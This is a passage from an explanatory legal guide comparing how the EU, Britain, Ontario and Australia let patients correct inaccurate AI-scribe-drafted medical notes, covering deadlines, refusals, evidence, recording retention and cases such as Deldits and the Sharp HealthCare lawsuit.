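Clinics in the European Union and Britain have to correct inaccurate patient data even if nobody asks, and they normally have one month to answer a patient who requests a correction. If a clinic refuses, the patient can complain to a data protection regulator, which can order the change. Ontario and Australia have similar rules, with different deadlines and exceptions.

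### A duty that doesn't depend on a request

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. An organisation must take every reasonable step to erase or correct, without delay, data that are inaccurate for the purpose it uses them for. This duty applies to a medical note even if the patient never reads it.

The duty to correct a record falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For an AI-drafted note, that is usually the hospital or practice. The scribe vendor is normally a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf and must help it answer patients' requests. The draft French guide *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (Renner, Valois and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to clinicians in independent practice, who are responsible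 for any AI tool they choose to use.

HIPAA's amendment rule contains no such duty, which matters most when an error affects many patients. Suppose a practice discovers that its scribe has been inventing examinations in its notes of telephone consultations, as two products did in the Fox audit. An American practice could comply with the rule by dealing only with the notes that patients complain about. A European practice that knew of the fault and never looked at its other telephone notes would struggle to show that it had taken every reasonable step. How many notes it would have to check is less clear, because the GDPR doesn't define a reasonable step.

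The GDPR covers information about any identifiable person and has no equivalent of the designated record set. It therefore applies to the recording, the transcript and the unsigned draft for as long as the clinic or its vendor keeps them. This gives European patients a clearer claim than Americans to a copy of the recording, if they ask before it is deleted.

### Making the request

Article 16 gives patients the right to have inaccurate data rectified and the right to have incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a supplementary statement. Rectification would fix a note that records five drinks a day instead of five a week, and completion would fix one that leaves out the advice to bring a child back after three days of fever. Patients don't have to know which right applies, as long as they explain what is wrong.

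The GDPR lets a patient ask for a correction in any form, including by letter, by email or at the desk, although a written request is easier to prove. The clinic can ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking. It can't charge a fee unless the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

Suppose the man with the wrong alcohol figure is a patient at a clinic in Dublin, which receives his request on 1 March. Under Article 12(3), the clinic must tell him by 1 April what it has done. It can take two more months, until 1 June, if the complexity or number of requests makes that necessary, but it must tell him about the extension and the reasons for it by 1 April. A request to correct one figure in one note seems unlikely to be complex enough to justify an extension.

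Article 16 requires rectification without undue delay, so the one-month limit is a maximum. If the chart of a patient about to have an operation lists a false penicillin allergy, the hospital shouldn't wait until the last week of the month to correct it.

Some clinics keep recordings for much less than a month. OLVG in Amsterdam deletes its audio after a week, so a recording made there on 20 February would be gone before a request arrived on 1 March. As in the United States, it helps to ask the clinic early to keep the recording.

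If the clinic refuses, it must give its reasons within a month and tell the patient they can complain to the regulator or go to court. It can refuse if the entry is accurate, or if it can show that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. National law can add other restrictions.

Unlike an American provider, a European clinic can't refuse to correct information simply because another organisation created it. If the clinic holds a copy of a hospital's medication list, it is responsible for the accuracy of that copy. It may still want to ask the hospital before changing a dose, which could justify taking longer.

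Unlike HIPAA, the GDPR gives patients no express right to attach a statement of disagreement when a correction is refused. A patient can argue that the note is incomplete and ask to add a supplementary statement, but the clinic may reply that nothing is missing. Britain's data protection regulator advises organisations to record that the person disputes the entry, and why, but only as good practice.

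### Limiting the use of a disputed entry

Under Article 18, patients who dispute an entry can ask the clinic to restrict its use while the clinic checks whether it is accurate. Meanwhile, the clinic can keep the entry but can use it only with the patient's consent, for legal claims, to protect another person's rights or for important reasons of public interest. The clinic must tell the patient before lifting the restriction.

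In Dublin, the man could ask the clinic not to use the figure of five drinks a day in a referral or an insurance report while it considers his request. HIPAA's amendment rule has no comparable provision, so an American clinic can keep relying on a disputed entry until it decides.

Restricting information that affects treatment can be risky. Suppose a patient disputes a penicillin allergy and the clinic hides the entry while it checks. If the allergy is real, another doctor could prescribe penicillin without seeing a warning. The exceptions in Article 18 allow the use of restricted data to protect the rights of another person, but they don't mention the patient's own safety.

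The patient can avoid this by agreeing that clinicians may still see the entry, with a label showing that it is in dispute. For allergies and medicines, this will usually be safer than hiding the entry, since the next doctor can ask the patient about it. Hiding makes more sense when the entry could damage the patient's reputation and no one needs it for treatment.

### Regulators, courts and the new British rules

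A patient in the EU can complain to the national data protection regulator, which can investigate and order the clinic to correct the data. The patient can also go to court without complaining to the regulator first, and can claim compensation for harm caused by a breach, including distress. HIPAA does not give patients a right to sue.

Britain kept the GDPR's rights to rectification and restriction when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed some of the procedure. Since June 2026, organisations have had to make it easy for people to complain to them about how they handle personal data, for example by providing an electronic form. They must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days, look into it and report the outcome without undue delay.

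A British patient can complain to the practice about a refusal, or about getting no reply, before going to the regulator. The practice has 30 days to acknowledge the complaint, but the Act sets no fixed date for the outcome. A practice that has already taken a month to refuse a correction could therefore take several more weeks to reconsider.

Under the Act, the one-month period starts only when the organisation has received any proof of identity it was entitled to request. Patients who send the request through an account the surgery has already verified are less likely to be delayed by an identity check.

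### How accurate, and how much proof?

The GDPR doesn't specify how a patient should prove that an entry is wrong. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, addressed this in March 2025 in a case about an asylum register. According to the court's press release, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), Hungary granted an Iranian refugee status in 2014 on the basis of their transgender identity. Certificates from specialists in psychiatry and gynaecology stated that this person, born female, had a male gender identity, but the asylum authority registered the person as female.

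In 2022, the refugee used the same certificates to ask for a correction. The authority refused because the refugee had not proved that they had undergone gender reassignment surgery.

The court held that whether data are accurate and complete depends on the purpose for which the organisation collected them. If the register recorded gender to identify people, the entry would appear to refer to the gender identity the person lived in, rather than the one assigned at birth. The court left it to the Hungarian judges to apply this test.

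Under the operative part of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025), an authority may ask for "relevant and sufficient evidence" that it can reasonably require to establish that the data are inaccurate, but it may never insist on proof of surgery. According to the press release, such proof was not needed to keep the register reliable, because a medical certificate could be enough.

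The ruling concerns gender in public registers, so applying it to consultation notes takes some interpretation. Its test of purpose extends to them fairly easily, because Article 5 applies that test to all personal data. Clinicians record how much a patient drinks to assess health risks and choose treatments. An entry of five drinks a day, seven times the true figure, is clearly inaccurate for that purpose.

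Smaller errors are harder to judge because a medical record has several purposes. Suppose a note states that a patient walked to the surgery when a neighbour drove them. The error may make no difference to the treatment of an ear infection, but it could matter a great deal if the patient later claims a disability benefit and the tribunal reads the note. A clinic that judges accuracy only by the needs of the original consultation may overlook this, so patients should explain in the request how else someone might use the entry.

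The test for evidence could help patients whose recordings no longer exist. A clinic that has deleted the audio could hardly argue that it is reasonable to demand a recording. It could reasonably ask for evidence the patient is likely to have, such as a prescription, a test report or notes written after the appointment. *Deldits* doesn't settle whether the patient's word is enough when there is no other evidence. The refugee had medical certificates, but a patient who disputes the record of what they told the doctor about alcohol may have only their own memory.

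British courts can take *Deldits* into account, but it doesn't bind them because the court decided it after Britain had left the EU.

### When the computer can't make the correction

An Irish patient's complaint shows how a regulator may treat the limits of a record system. The Data Protection Commission's *Case Studies Accuracy* describes a patient whose name a healthcare group spelled without the *síneadh fada*, the accent that marks a long vowel in Irish. He asked for rectification under Article 16, and the group refused.

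The group explained that its patient administration system treated such characters as commands, which affected how it stored and processed data. The system also sent information to other systems, including those for laboratory tests, radiology and cardiology, which couldn't handle the accent either. The group was due to replace the administration system in 2019 or 2020, but the new one would not support the accent.

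The regulator accepted the refusal. It noted that the right to rectification is not absolute and that controllers must take reasonable steps in the circumstances. The hospitals held the data to provide health care and identified patients by number rather than by name alone. The regulator also concluded that changing the system would be expensive and could cause errors in matching records, which would put the patient at greater risk.

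The regulator still asked the group to add an addendum to his file showing that the accent is part of his name, and to keep him informed about any system that could display it. It also referred him to the Irish language commissioner, because the group had committed, without setting a date, to making its computer systems compatible with the language.

The decision is defensible on safety grounds, but the group had chosen a replacement with the same limitation, and that choice became part of the reason for refusing. If regulators accepted this too readily, hospitals would have an incentive to buy software that makes it hard to correct records, because they could cite the difficulty when patients ask for corrections.

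For errors that affect care, the same reasoning favours correction. The hospitals could treat the man safely without the accent, but they couldn't safely treat a patient whose chart gives ten times the right dose. A system that couldn't correct the dose would defeat the purpose of the record. A hospital whose software locks signed notes could still add an addendum, as the Irish group had to. Whether that is enough depends on whether the next doctor sees it.

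### Online requests under the European Health Data Space

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) will eventually let EU patients request some corrections through an official website or app. It sets up the European Health Data Space, a common framework for sharing electronic health records. According to the regulation, people who can see their data more easily are expected to notice more errors, including records filed under the wrong patient.

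Article 6 requires these services to let patients request rectification easily online. The controller must check the information in the request with a relevant health professional "where appropriate". A doctor would need to check a disputed diagnosis, for example, but not a telephone number. *Right of natural persons to rectification*, a note by the Dutch health-data consultancy Ringholm, reports that the original controllers will process the requests, citing a European Commission presentation. Patients will therefore have a new way to send a request to the clinic, which will still make the decision.

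The regulation sets no separate deadline for rectification, so the GDPR's one-month limit still applies. The main gains are that patients won't have to work out where to send a request and can make it for free. They will also be able to authorise someone else to use the service for them, which could help people who can't check their own notes.

These provisions take effect in stages:

| Date | Records |
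|---|---|
| 26 March 2029 | Patient summaries, electronic prescriptions and records of dispensed medicines |
| 26 March 2031 | Medical images, test results and discharge reports |

AI scribes mainly produce ordinary consultation notes, which are not on either list. Member states can add other types of record, but until they add consultation notes, patients will have to use the GDPR alone to correct most AI-drafted notes.

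Patients may still be able to catch some of the most dangerous errors in the patient summary, which includes allergies, current medicines, medical problems, relevant social history and the plan of care. If a scribe records a penicillin allergy the patient doesn't have and the entry reaches the summary, the patient will be able to challenge it there from 2029. The patient should also ask the clinic to correct the note, or the allergy could return to the summary.

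Patients will also gain two ways to act without waiting for a decision. Under Article 5, they can add their own information to the record, as California patients can with an addendum. The record must clearly show that this information came from the patient, and patients can't alter what clinicians have written. Under Article 8, they can limit which professionals see all or part of their data. A patient could use this to hide a disputed entry, but that would be risky if the entry turned out to be right. Clinicians may be able to see restricted data when someone's life is in danger, unless national law lets the patient opt out completely.

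Article 13 requires records to show which health professional and provider were responsible for each entry or update, and when it was made. This is stricter than HIPAA, which leaves the date and signature on an amendment optional. But Article 13 doesn't require the record to show that AI drafted the text. A signed note that names the doctor but not the AI tool could comply, and the patient wouldn't learn from it how the error arose. Member states can require more detail.

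Patients will be able to complain to a new national digital health authority, which must pass complaints about rectification to the data protection regulator. The regulator will handle these complaints and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit. The digital health authorities must also report every two years on how organisations have handled patients' requests, which should provide data that is scarce now.

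### French advice on AI-drafted reports

France's health quality authority, HAS, and its data protection regulator, CNIL, have jointly drafted a guide with some of the most specific official advice in the EU on checking AI-drafted medical reports. The draft is dated 16 February 2026, and health organisations and professionals could comment on it from 5 March to 16 April, according to the Paris hospital group AP-HP (2026). The guide is separate from a March 2026 CNIL factsheet on developing and evaluating health AI, as the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys explains.

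In their draft, Renner and colleagues say the professional treating the patient should review AI results before they enter the medical record. They add that someone who wasn't at the consultation, such as a medical secretary, should not validate a report written by an AI scribe, because they couldn't tell which parts the software had made up.

This closes a gap in Rhode Island's law, which requires a review but doesn't specify who should do it. A secretary can correct spelling or notice an impossible date, but only someone who was there is likely to know that the doctor never tested the patient's reflexes. The draft presents this as a habit for every case, but doesn't describe it as a legal obligation. It also doesn't solve the problem of clinicians who were present but sign without reading carefully.

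Other recommendations would make errors easier to prevent or trace. Clinicians may need to describe parts of the physical examination aloud so that the scribe can include them. Reports should name the AI system, its version and the doctor who validated the text. NHS England also recommends a line about the scribe, but recording the version as well would help a hospital find other notes from the same faulty release.

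The draft also recommends keeping AI-generated results in a dedicated part of the patient's file, marked with their source, for as long as the rest of the record. If hospitals applied this to the scribe's unedited note, a patient could find out whether an error came from the software or from the doctor's editing. The unedited note wouldn't prove what anyone had said, though, and it would give hospitals another copy of the error to manage, which is a drawback if other staff can read it.

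HAS and CNIL adopted the final guide on 18 November 2026. According to Frapin (2026), in *IA en santé*, it clarifies existing rules without creating new obligations, and answers practical questions such as who must validate an AI-generated report. Loupia (2026), in *La HAS et la CNIL listent les obligations des cabinets médicaux*, reports that doctors in private practice must validate every decision they make with the help of AI. Patients must also agree before a clinician records their voice. Being asked should at least tell French patients that a scribe may have drafted their note, which many English patients don't know. The CNIL's *IA en contexte de soins* presents the guide as a way for health organisations to respect patients' rights over their data.

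### Ontario

Canada has no single law on correcting medical records. In Ontario, the Personal Health Information Protection Act (PHIPA) covers *health information custodians*, which include doctors, clinics and hospitals. Section 11 requires them to take reasonable steps to keep the information they use as accurate, complete and up to date as its purpose requires. As under the GDPR, they must do this even if no one requests a correction.

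In guidance on AI scribes, the province's privacy commissioner holds custodians accountable for the tools they use and expects them to check the notes for accuracy. Approved products made mistakes in the province's own tests, so buying from an approved supplier is a poor substitute for that check.

Under section 55, patients can ask for a correction once the custodian has given them access to the record. A formal request must be in writing, though a custodian can also act on an oral one. The custodian has 30 days to agree or refuse, and can take up to 30 more if answering sooner would unreasonably interfere with its work or if it needs to consult others. A custodian that misses the deadline counts as having refused, so the patient can complain straight away.

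The patient has to show the custodian that the record is inaccurate or incomplete for the purposes for which the custodian uses it, and supply the information needed to correct it. This puts more of the burden on the patient than the European accuracy principle does. The man in Toronto could easily provide the right number of drinks, but without a recording it would be harder to show that he gave that number during the appointment.

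Custodians can refuse frivolous or vexatious requests. They also don't have to correct a record that someone else created if they lack the knowledge, expertise and authority to do so. This exception is narrower than HIPAA's exception for records created by others. Custodians can also refuse to correct a professional opinion or observation that a custodian made in good faith.

A custodian that agrees to a correction must record the right information and strike out the wrong text but keep it legible. If that isn't possible, it can label the wrong information as incorrect and store it separately, with a link so that people can trace it. A reader is less likely to miss this kind of correction than an addendum at the bottom of a long note.

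If the custodian refuses, the patient can write a concise statement of disagreement. The custodian must attach the statement to the record and include it when disclosing the disputed information. HIPAA lets providers send a summary instead, so the next doctor is more likely to read the patient's own words in Ontario than in the United States.

The patient can also complain to the privacy commissioner within six months. The commissioner can review the decision and order a correction. Under HIPAA, patients can't get an independent decision on whether the record should change. PHIPA provides no appeal against a correction order, so anyone challenging one has to ask a court for judicial review.

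### Australia

Australian Privacy Principle 13, part of the federal Privacy Act 1988, covers federal agencies and private clinics of any size. State and territory laws generally cover public hospitals, so a patient may need to follow different procedures to correct a GP's note and a public hospital's discharge letter.

An organisation must take reasonable steps to correct personal information if the patient asks, or if it is otherwise satisfied that the information is wrong. A practice must therefore act if its own checks find a record of an examination that never happened. A separate principle requires the practice to take reasonable steps to make sure that information is accurate when it collects, uses or discloses it.

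The Australian principle covers information that is inaccurate, out of date, incomplete, irrelevant or misleading, given the organisation's purpose for holding it. The "irrelevant" and "misleading" categories are especially useful for AI-drafted notes. If a patient mentions their marriage during an appointment for a sprained ankle, a scribe may record the remark, which could be accurate but irrelevant. The chemotherapy "advice" in the Amsterdam cardiology draft is an example of misleading information.

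Federal agencies have 30 days to respond. Private organisations must respond within a reasonable period, which the national privacy regulator normally takes to mean within 30 days. Neither can charge for the request or the correction.

There is no list of exceptions for medical records. A clinic can refuse if it considers the information correct or if no further step would be reasonable. It generally has to give written reasons and explain how to complain. "Reasonable steps" gives the clinic some discretion, much as it did in the Irish case, but a clinic would find it hard to justify refusing a simple addendum about a wrong medicine as unreasonable.

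If the clinic refuses to make a correction, the patient can ask it to attach a statement that the information is inaccurate or misleading. The clinic must take reasonable steps to make the statement apparent to anyone who uses the information. A statement in a separate folder that nobody opens would probably not meet this requirement. In an electronic record, the clinic could put a visible warning next to the disputed entry.

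A patient who is still dissatisfied should complain to the clinic and normally allow it 30 days to respond. The patient can then go to the privacy regulator, which can investigate, try to settle the dispute and make a formal determination.

### How the rules compare

The GDPR and the rules in Ontario and Australia go further than HIPAA in two ways: the organisation has some duty to correct errors that no patient has reported, and someone outside it can decide whether it was right to refuse a correction. HIPAA and the rules in Ontario and Australia are clearer than the GDPR about a patient's right to attach a statement after a refusal. In the table, every request is received on 1 March.

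| Rules | Duty to act unasked | Deadline | Grounds for refusal | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA (United States) | None to look for errors | 30 April, or 30 May if extended | The entry is accurate and complete, someone else created it, it is outside the designated record set, or the patient has no right to inspect it | Complaint to HHS, but no appeal against the refusal and no right to sue under HIPAA |
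| GDPR (EU and Britain) | Every reasonable step to correct inaccurate data | 1 April, or 1 June if extended | The entry is accurate for its purpose, the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, or national law restricts the right | Regulator, which can order a correction, or a court |
| PHIPA (Ontario) | Reasonable steps to keep information accurate | 31 March, or 30 April if extended | The patient has not shown an error, the custodian can't judge someone else's record, the entry is a good-faith opinion or observation, or the request is frivolous or vexatious | Privacy commissioner, who can order a correction, subject to judicial review |
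| Privacy Principle 13 (Australia) | Reasonable steps once the organisation is satisfied that information is wrong | 31 March for federal agencies; a reasonable period for private clinics, normally no later than 31 March | The information is correct for its purpose, or no further step is reasonable | Privacy regulator, which can make a formal determination |

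## Deciding whether an AI-drafted note is wrong

A clinic that receives a correction request has to work out what kind of statement the patient is disputing and what evidence exists. Errors of fact are the easiest to get corrected, while clinical opinions are much harder to change, even when they turn out to be mistaken. AI scribes complicate this because a draft can contain a sentence that reads like a doctor's opinion even though no doctor ever held it.

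### Fact and opinion

According to the Data Protection Commission's *Can I Use the GDPR to have my medical records amended*, written for Irish patients, the rights to rectification and erasure rarely apply to medical opinions, diagnoses and clinical treatment notes. Unlike a date of birth, which never changes and is easy to verify, a diagnosis records what a clinician thought given the information available that day. The regulator compares it to "a snapshot in time". If a GP diagnoses asthma in March and a specialist rules it out in June, the March entry is still an accurate record of the GP's diagnosis, and it explains why the GP prescribed an inhaler.

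When a diagnosis later proves wrong, Britain's data protection regulator similarly expects the record to show both the original diagnosis and the final finding, and to make clear which is current. A record that still listed asthma as a current condition in July would be inaccurate.

The Irish regulator won't decide whether a diagnosis was medically correct, because it has neither the authority nor the expertise. It suggests that the patient ask for a supplementary statement, which might note the disagreement or point to a more recent diagnosis.

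Most clinical treatment notes mix opinions with plain facts such as doses and dates. The regulator accepts that patients can have factual errors in their records rectified, so a clinic should judge a note statement by statement. For example, a note might say "Five drinks a day; stomach pain probably due to alcohol" when the patient has five drinks a week. The clinic should correct the number and ask the doctor whether the opinion still stands. The original opinion can stay in the record because the doctor did hold it, but the next reader needs to know that it was based on a wrong figure.

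It also helps to separate facts about the patient from what somebody said at the visit. Long after deleting the recording, a clinic can check whether a man takes methadone by asking him and his pharmacy, which is usually enough for treatment. But the clinic can't check in the same way whether he mentioned chest pain on 20 February, which may matter more to a court.

### A dispute about a telephone call

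A Spanish case shows how hard it can be to challenge a medical report from memory. The Catalan Data Protection Authority's *Resolution of the rights protection procedure no. PT 94/2022* describes a patient of the Parc Taulí hospital group in Sabadell who suspected that he had systemic mastocytosis, a disease in which certain immune cells build up in the organs. His doctor's June 2022 report stated that she had discussed this with internal medicine and that he was not thought to meet the criteria. He wanted the report to include the broader conclusion he remembered her giving by telephone, that she and her superiors had ruled out systemic disease in general.

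The hospital's data protection officer asked the doctor whether the report needed correcting. Four days later, the doctor and the head of the digestive department replied that they had reviewed the patient's records and that the report was accurate and complete. The hospital refused the patient's request, and the authority dismissed his complaint. Spanish law requires people to attach supporting documents to a rectification request where necessary, and he had only his account of the call.

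The authority named three things that could have shown the entry to be inaccurate: a medical report confirming the error, an admission of error by the doctor and, as a last resort, text that made no sense on its face or clearly contradicted the rest of the records.

The result is understandable on that evidence, but the hospital's check was partly circular because the doctor confirmed her report by rereading records that included it. The hospital's reply also didn't address what she remembered saying on the phone.

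The patient had also asked whether the hospital recorded doctors' calls and how he could request a recording. The authority set this aside as a general inquiry because he hadn't asked for his own data, such as the recording of a particular call. Patients who want a scribe recording should therefore ask for a copy and give the date of the appointment.

The case didn't involve an AI scribe, but the authority's last resort could help patients with AI-drafted notes. For example, if a note of a telephone consultation includes findings from an abdominal examination, it contradicts itself, and the patient can show this without a recording.

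### When the software drafted the opinion

Suppose a woman sees her GP about palpitations. The GP orders a heart tracing and blood tests but hasn't decided on a cause. The scribe's draft contains the line "Impression: anxiety", and the GP signs it without noticing the line. When the woman asks for a correction, the clinic replies that it doesn't change clinical opinions.

The clinic can argue that a doctor who signs a note adopts its text. Doctors have long signed letters that a secretary typed or a junior colleague drafted, and readers treat those letters as the doctor's own. The next clinician has to be able to rely on a signed diagnosis without asking who wrote the first version. This rule also protects patients, because without it a doctor could avoid responsibility for any sentence by blaming the software.

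The Irish regulator protects old diagnoses because they are true records of what a clinician thought. If the GP never thought that anxiety was the cause, the woman can answer that the same reasoning supports her request, because the note makes an error of fact by recording an opinion nobody held.

In *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, Häuselmann and Custers (2024) consider it premature to treat AI output as opinion, partly because AI systems lack common sense and legal personality. They accept that rectification shouldn't force an organisation to change its value judgements, since that would interfere with its freedom of expression, but they doubt that an organisation can claim this freedom for machine-generated text. They disagree with Wachter and Mittelstadt, who read the European case law as excluding inferred data from rectification because such data are opinions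 and assessments.

Doctors' organisations have given patients another argument, probably unintentionally. In *Raphael v. Mantei*, the Washington State case about access to a scribe recording, the AMA and its allies opposed access, writing that such preliminary material "does not contain a practitioner's professional judgment". That description fits an unedited draft just as well. If it is right, a sentence that passes unchanged from the draft into the record reflects professional judgement only if the doctor considered it.

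The signature is a good reason to hold the GP responsible for the line and to presume that she agreed with it, but it shouldn't count as proof that she did. The clinic can ask her whether she held that view when she signed. She has a reason to say yes, because saying no means admitting that she signed without reading properly, so the clinic can also compare her answer with what she did next. If she ordered heart tests and never discussed anxiety, she probably hadn't settled on anxiety as the explanation.

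A doctor who honestly doesn't remember making a diagnosis when asked weeks later may still have made it. Abridge (2025), a company that sells AI scribes, described a doctor at Sharp HealthCare in San Diego who made a diagnosis during a long visit and had forgotten it by the end, but the scribe included it in the note. The anecdote is marketing, but it is plausible.

The distinction matters especially under Ontario law, which lets a custodian refuse to correct a professional opinion that a custodian made in good faith. A patient could argue that an AI-drafted opinion was not made by a custodian. HIPAA has no separate exception for opinions, so to refuse the correction, an American clinic would have to judge the entry accurate and complete.

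### Who has to prove it

Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to show that it takes reasonable steps to keep data accurate. Häuselmann and Custers argue that a person who requests rectification must still prove the error. They derive a "standard of objective verifiability" from European court decisions. This standard requires the person to supply evidence that others can check. Dutch courts, for example, have required inaccuracies to be easily and objectively verifiable. A name or date of birth readily meets this standard.

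There is often no objective evidence to show whether data inferred by an AI system are accurate. Nobody can check a prediction until the event happens or fails to happen. If the system infers an emotion, only the person concerned knows what they felt, and Häuselmann and Custers conclude that the person's own statement is too subjective to count as objective evidence. An organisation could therefore refuse to correct inferred data that are probably wrong.

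This argument applies directly to some of what scribes write. In the study of simulated consultations mentioned earlier, a scribe described a psychiatric patient as "euphoric". A real patient could have done little more than deny it. Most of a visit note, though, describes what people said or did, which a recording can often confirm. Once the clinic deletes the recording, a dispute over whether the patient said five drinks a day or five a week may be almost as hard to settle as one about mood.

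Häuselmann and Custers wrote before the *Deldits* judgment limited the evidence an organisation can demand, but that limit doesn't help much when neither side has any. The signed note then stays as it is unless somebody decides to change it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A clinician's memory of a visit fades quickly. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day will see about 500 others in the next five weeks, and will probably reread the disputed note to remember the visit.

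Patients have far fewer visits to remember than doctors do, and they know some of the facts firsthand. But they can misunderstand what a doctor tells them, or want the note changed because of a compensation claim. A patient's memory is better evidence of whether the doctor pressed on their stomach than of exactly how the doctor described the cause of the pain. Something the patient wrote the same day, such as a message to a relative, deserves more weight than a recollection two months later.

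It is easier to prove a patient right with a transcript than to prove them wrong. Suppose the note has "five a day" but the patient remembers saying "five a week". If the transcript has "five a week", the mistake very likely arose after speech recognition. If the transcript also has "five a day", the software may have misheard the patient.

If the recording is audible, it settles most disputes about what was said. It can't show a nod, and it may not reveal whether a doctor listened to the patient's chest without commenting.

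An edit history, where the system keeps one, shows what the scribe drafted and what the clinician changed. If the GP typed "anxiety" herself, it was her opinion, but if the scribe drafted the word and she signed the note ten seconds after opening it, the clinic will struggle to defend it as a considered judgement. A doctor can also leave a sentence unedited because it is correct, so the history can't show whether a statement is true.

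Scribes may also leave behind prompts and confidence scores, the software's estimates of how likely its output is to be right. Health systems have to decide which of these become part of the legal medical record, according to *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, from the American law firm Epstein Becker Green. A low score for the word "day" could support the man's account of his drinking, but he is unlikely to see it. *Always On*, from the insurer ProAssurance, reports that lawyers demand the record's metadata in most malpractice suits. A patient who only wants a correction has no comparable power to obtain it.

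### How soon the recording disappears

ProAssurance warns doctors that whether a scribe stores audio depends on its design and settings. Parsons Behle's *Using AI to Enhance Clinical Documentation* reports that The Permanente Medical Group kept no recordings from a ten-week trial with 3,442 physicians and more than 300,000 patient encounters. Other organisations keep recordings for between a week and three months.

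The table applies several of these practices to an appointment on 20 February. The clinic receives the correction request on 1 March, so its normal deadline is 1 April under the GDPR or 30 April under HIPAA.

| Practice | Recording deleted | Available on 1 March? | Available on 1 April? | Available on 30 April? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanente trial | Never kept | No | No | No |
| NHS England's suggestion | Once the clinician has signed the note | Probably not | No | No |
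| OLVG, Amsterdam | 27 February | No | No | No |
| UCLA Health | 6 March | Yes | No | No |
| Abridge at Sharp HealthCare, as alleged | About 22 March | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft's maximum | 21 May | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only Microsoft's maximum period is longer than both deadlines. Under most of the other practices, a clinic could answer on time and still decide after the best evidence was gone.

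American patients may be unable to hear the recording of a visit even if it still exists. Gail Renee Raphael wanted the audio of a telehealth visit during which her physician withdrew as her doctor. On 7 August 2026, a trial judge accepted the clinic's argument that the recording served an "administrative purpose" and was therefore exempt from Washington's law on access to records.

Clinics have an advantage in disputes about accuracy because only their staff can replay the audio. But if staff replay it to decide a correction request, the recording becomes harder to call purely administrative, just as it does when a doctor replays it to check a dose. Patients in Washington can at least add a concise statement of the correction to their record, according to the Washington Medical Commission, and they don't need the recording to do that.

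### Delete the recording or keep it?

Privacy is a strong reason to delete recordings. A recording contains much more than the note, including remarks about relatives, money or sex that the doctor had good reason to leave out. The longer a company stores it, the more chances someone has to steal it or use it for another purpose. A class action against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio alleges that the hospital let Abridge take recordings offsite and use them to improve its products (Van Alstin, *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*).

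The case for keeping recordings is that they are often the only evidence that doesn't depend on the clinic's or the patient's account. Deleting them also hurts the patient more than the clinic, because the signed note still supports the clinic's version and the patient has lost the best means of challenging it.

Clinics could address most of both concerns by deleting recordings after a fixed period, perhaps a month, and keeping only the few whose notes patients dispute. This would work only if patients knew about the scribe and could read the note in time, and if the vendor could exempt a single recording from automatic deletion.

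Article 18 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation to keep data it no longer needs if they need the data for a legal claim. It is less clear that an ordinary correction request would qualify.

### The Sharp HealthCare case

A San Diego lawsuit shows how a patient can have an interest in both deleting a recording and using it as evidence. Jose Saucedo had an appointment at a Sharp Rees-Stealy clinic in July 2025, three months after Sharp HealthCare began using Abridge. He alleges that he learned of the recording only when he read his notes, which stated that he had been told about it and had consented. He says neither was true. He also alleges that Abridge inserted such statements into charts automatically (De Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*).

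California law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it. According to the complaint, the clinic acknowledged the recording, apologised and told Saucedo that the file could remain on the vendor's servers for about a month. Sharp allegedly added that the vendor couldn't delete it immediately at his request (Fisher Phillips, *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings*, 2025).

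A patient filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare over its use of ambient AI on 26 November 2025. He is seeking damages and wants the court to have his medical records and those of other patients amended, according to Becker's Hospital Review, which obtained the complaint (*Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*). He estimates in the complaint that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 people.

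Whether Saucedo consented is a question of fact, so Sharp couldn't defend the sentence as a clinical opinion. The recording he wanted deleted might have been good evidence that the sentence was false, but it might not have settled the matter, because a clinician could have asked for consent before starting the recording. If the software added the sentence automatically, the sentence is poor evidence that anyone asked. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises businesses to turn off such automatic text and require staff to confirm consent manually.

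Sisson surveyed local hospitals about their use of scribes for the article *Does AI belong in the exam room?*, and Sharp declined to comment on the case. Saucedo's allegations remain unproven, and no ruling on them appears to have become public in the year after he filed the suit. TechTarget reports that patients brought a similar case against Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court in California in April 2026.

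### Five requests

When the evidence doesn't settle a dispute, the clinic can add a dated entry that makes clear whose account it is. It could write, "On 1 March the patient reported having about five drinks a week and said he had told the doctor this on 20 February." That entry is accurate whatever he said at the appointment, and the next doctor who reads it will know to ask about his drinking.

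The table suggests how a clinic could decide five common requests about signed AI-drafted notes. In each case, the original text should remain traceable.

| Request | Fact or opinion? | Best evidence | Reasonable decision | If the recording is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong drug:** the note lists cetirizine, but the doctor prescribed Cetraben | Fact | The prescription and the pharmacy's record | Correct it immediately | The prescription is still enough |
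| **Lost negation:** the note records chest pain, but the patient said there was none | Fact | The recording, then the transcript and the treatment plan | Correct it if the recording supports the patient, or if the transcript or plan makes the entry implausible | Ask the patient again and add the answer with its date |
| **Invented examination:** the note describes reflexes that nobody tested | Fact | The type of appointment, the clinician's account and the edit history | Correct it if the visit was by telephone or the clinician agrees that no test took place | If the clinician can't confirm the test, mark the finding as unconfirmed and repeat the test if it matters for care |
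| **Disputed diagnosis:** the note gives anxiety as the cause of palpitations | Opinion, if the clinician held it | The clinician's answer, the edit history and the tests or treatment that followed | Keep it with the patient's objection if the clinician held that view, and correct it if nobody did | Rely on the edit history and the treatment plan, and record any remaining doubt |
| **Omitted complaint:** the patient mentioned dizziness, but the note doesn't include it | Fact, though whether it belonged in the note is a clinical judgement | The recording, the transcript and any message the patient sent before the visit | Add it if it matters for care | Add it as the patient's own account, with the date they reported the omission |

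## Correcting the copies

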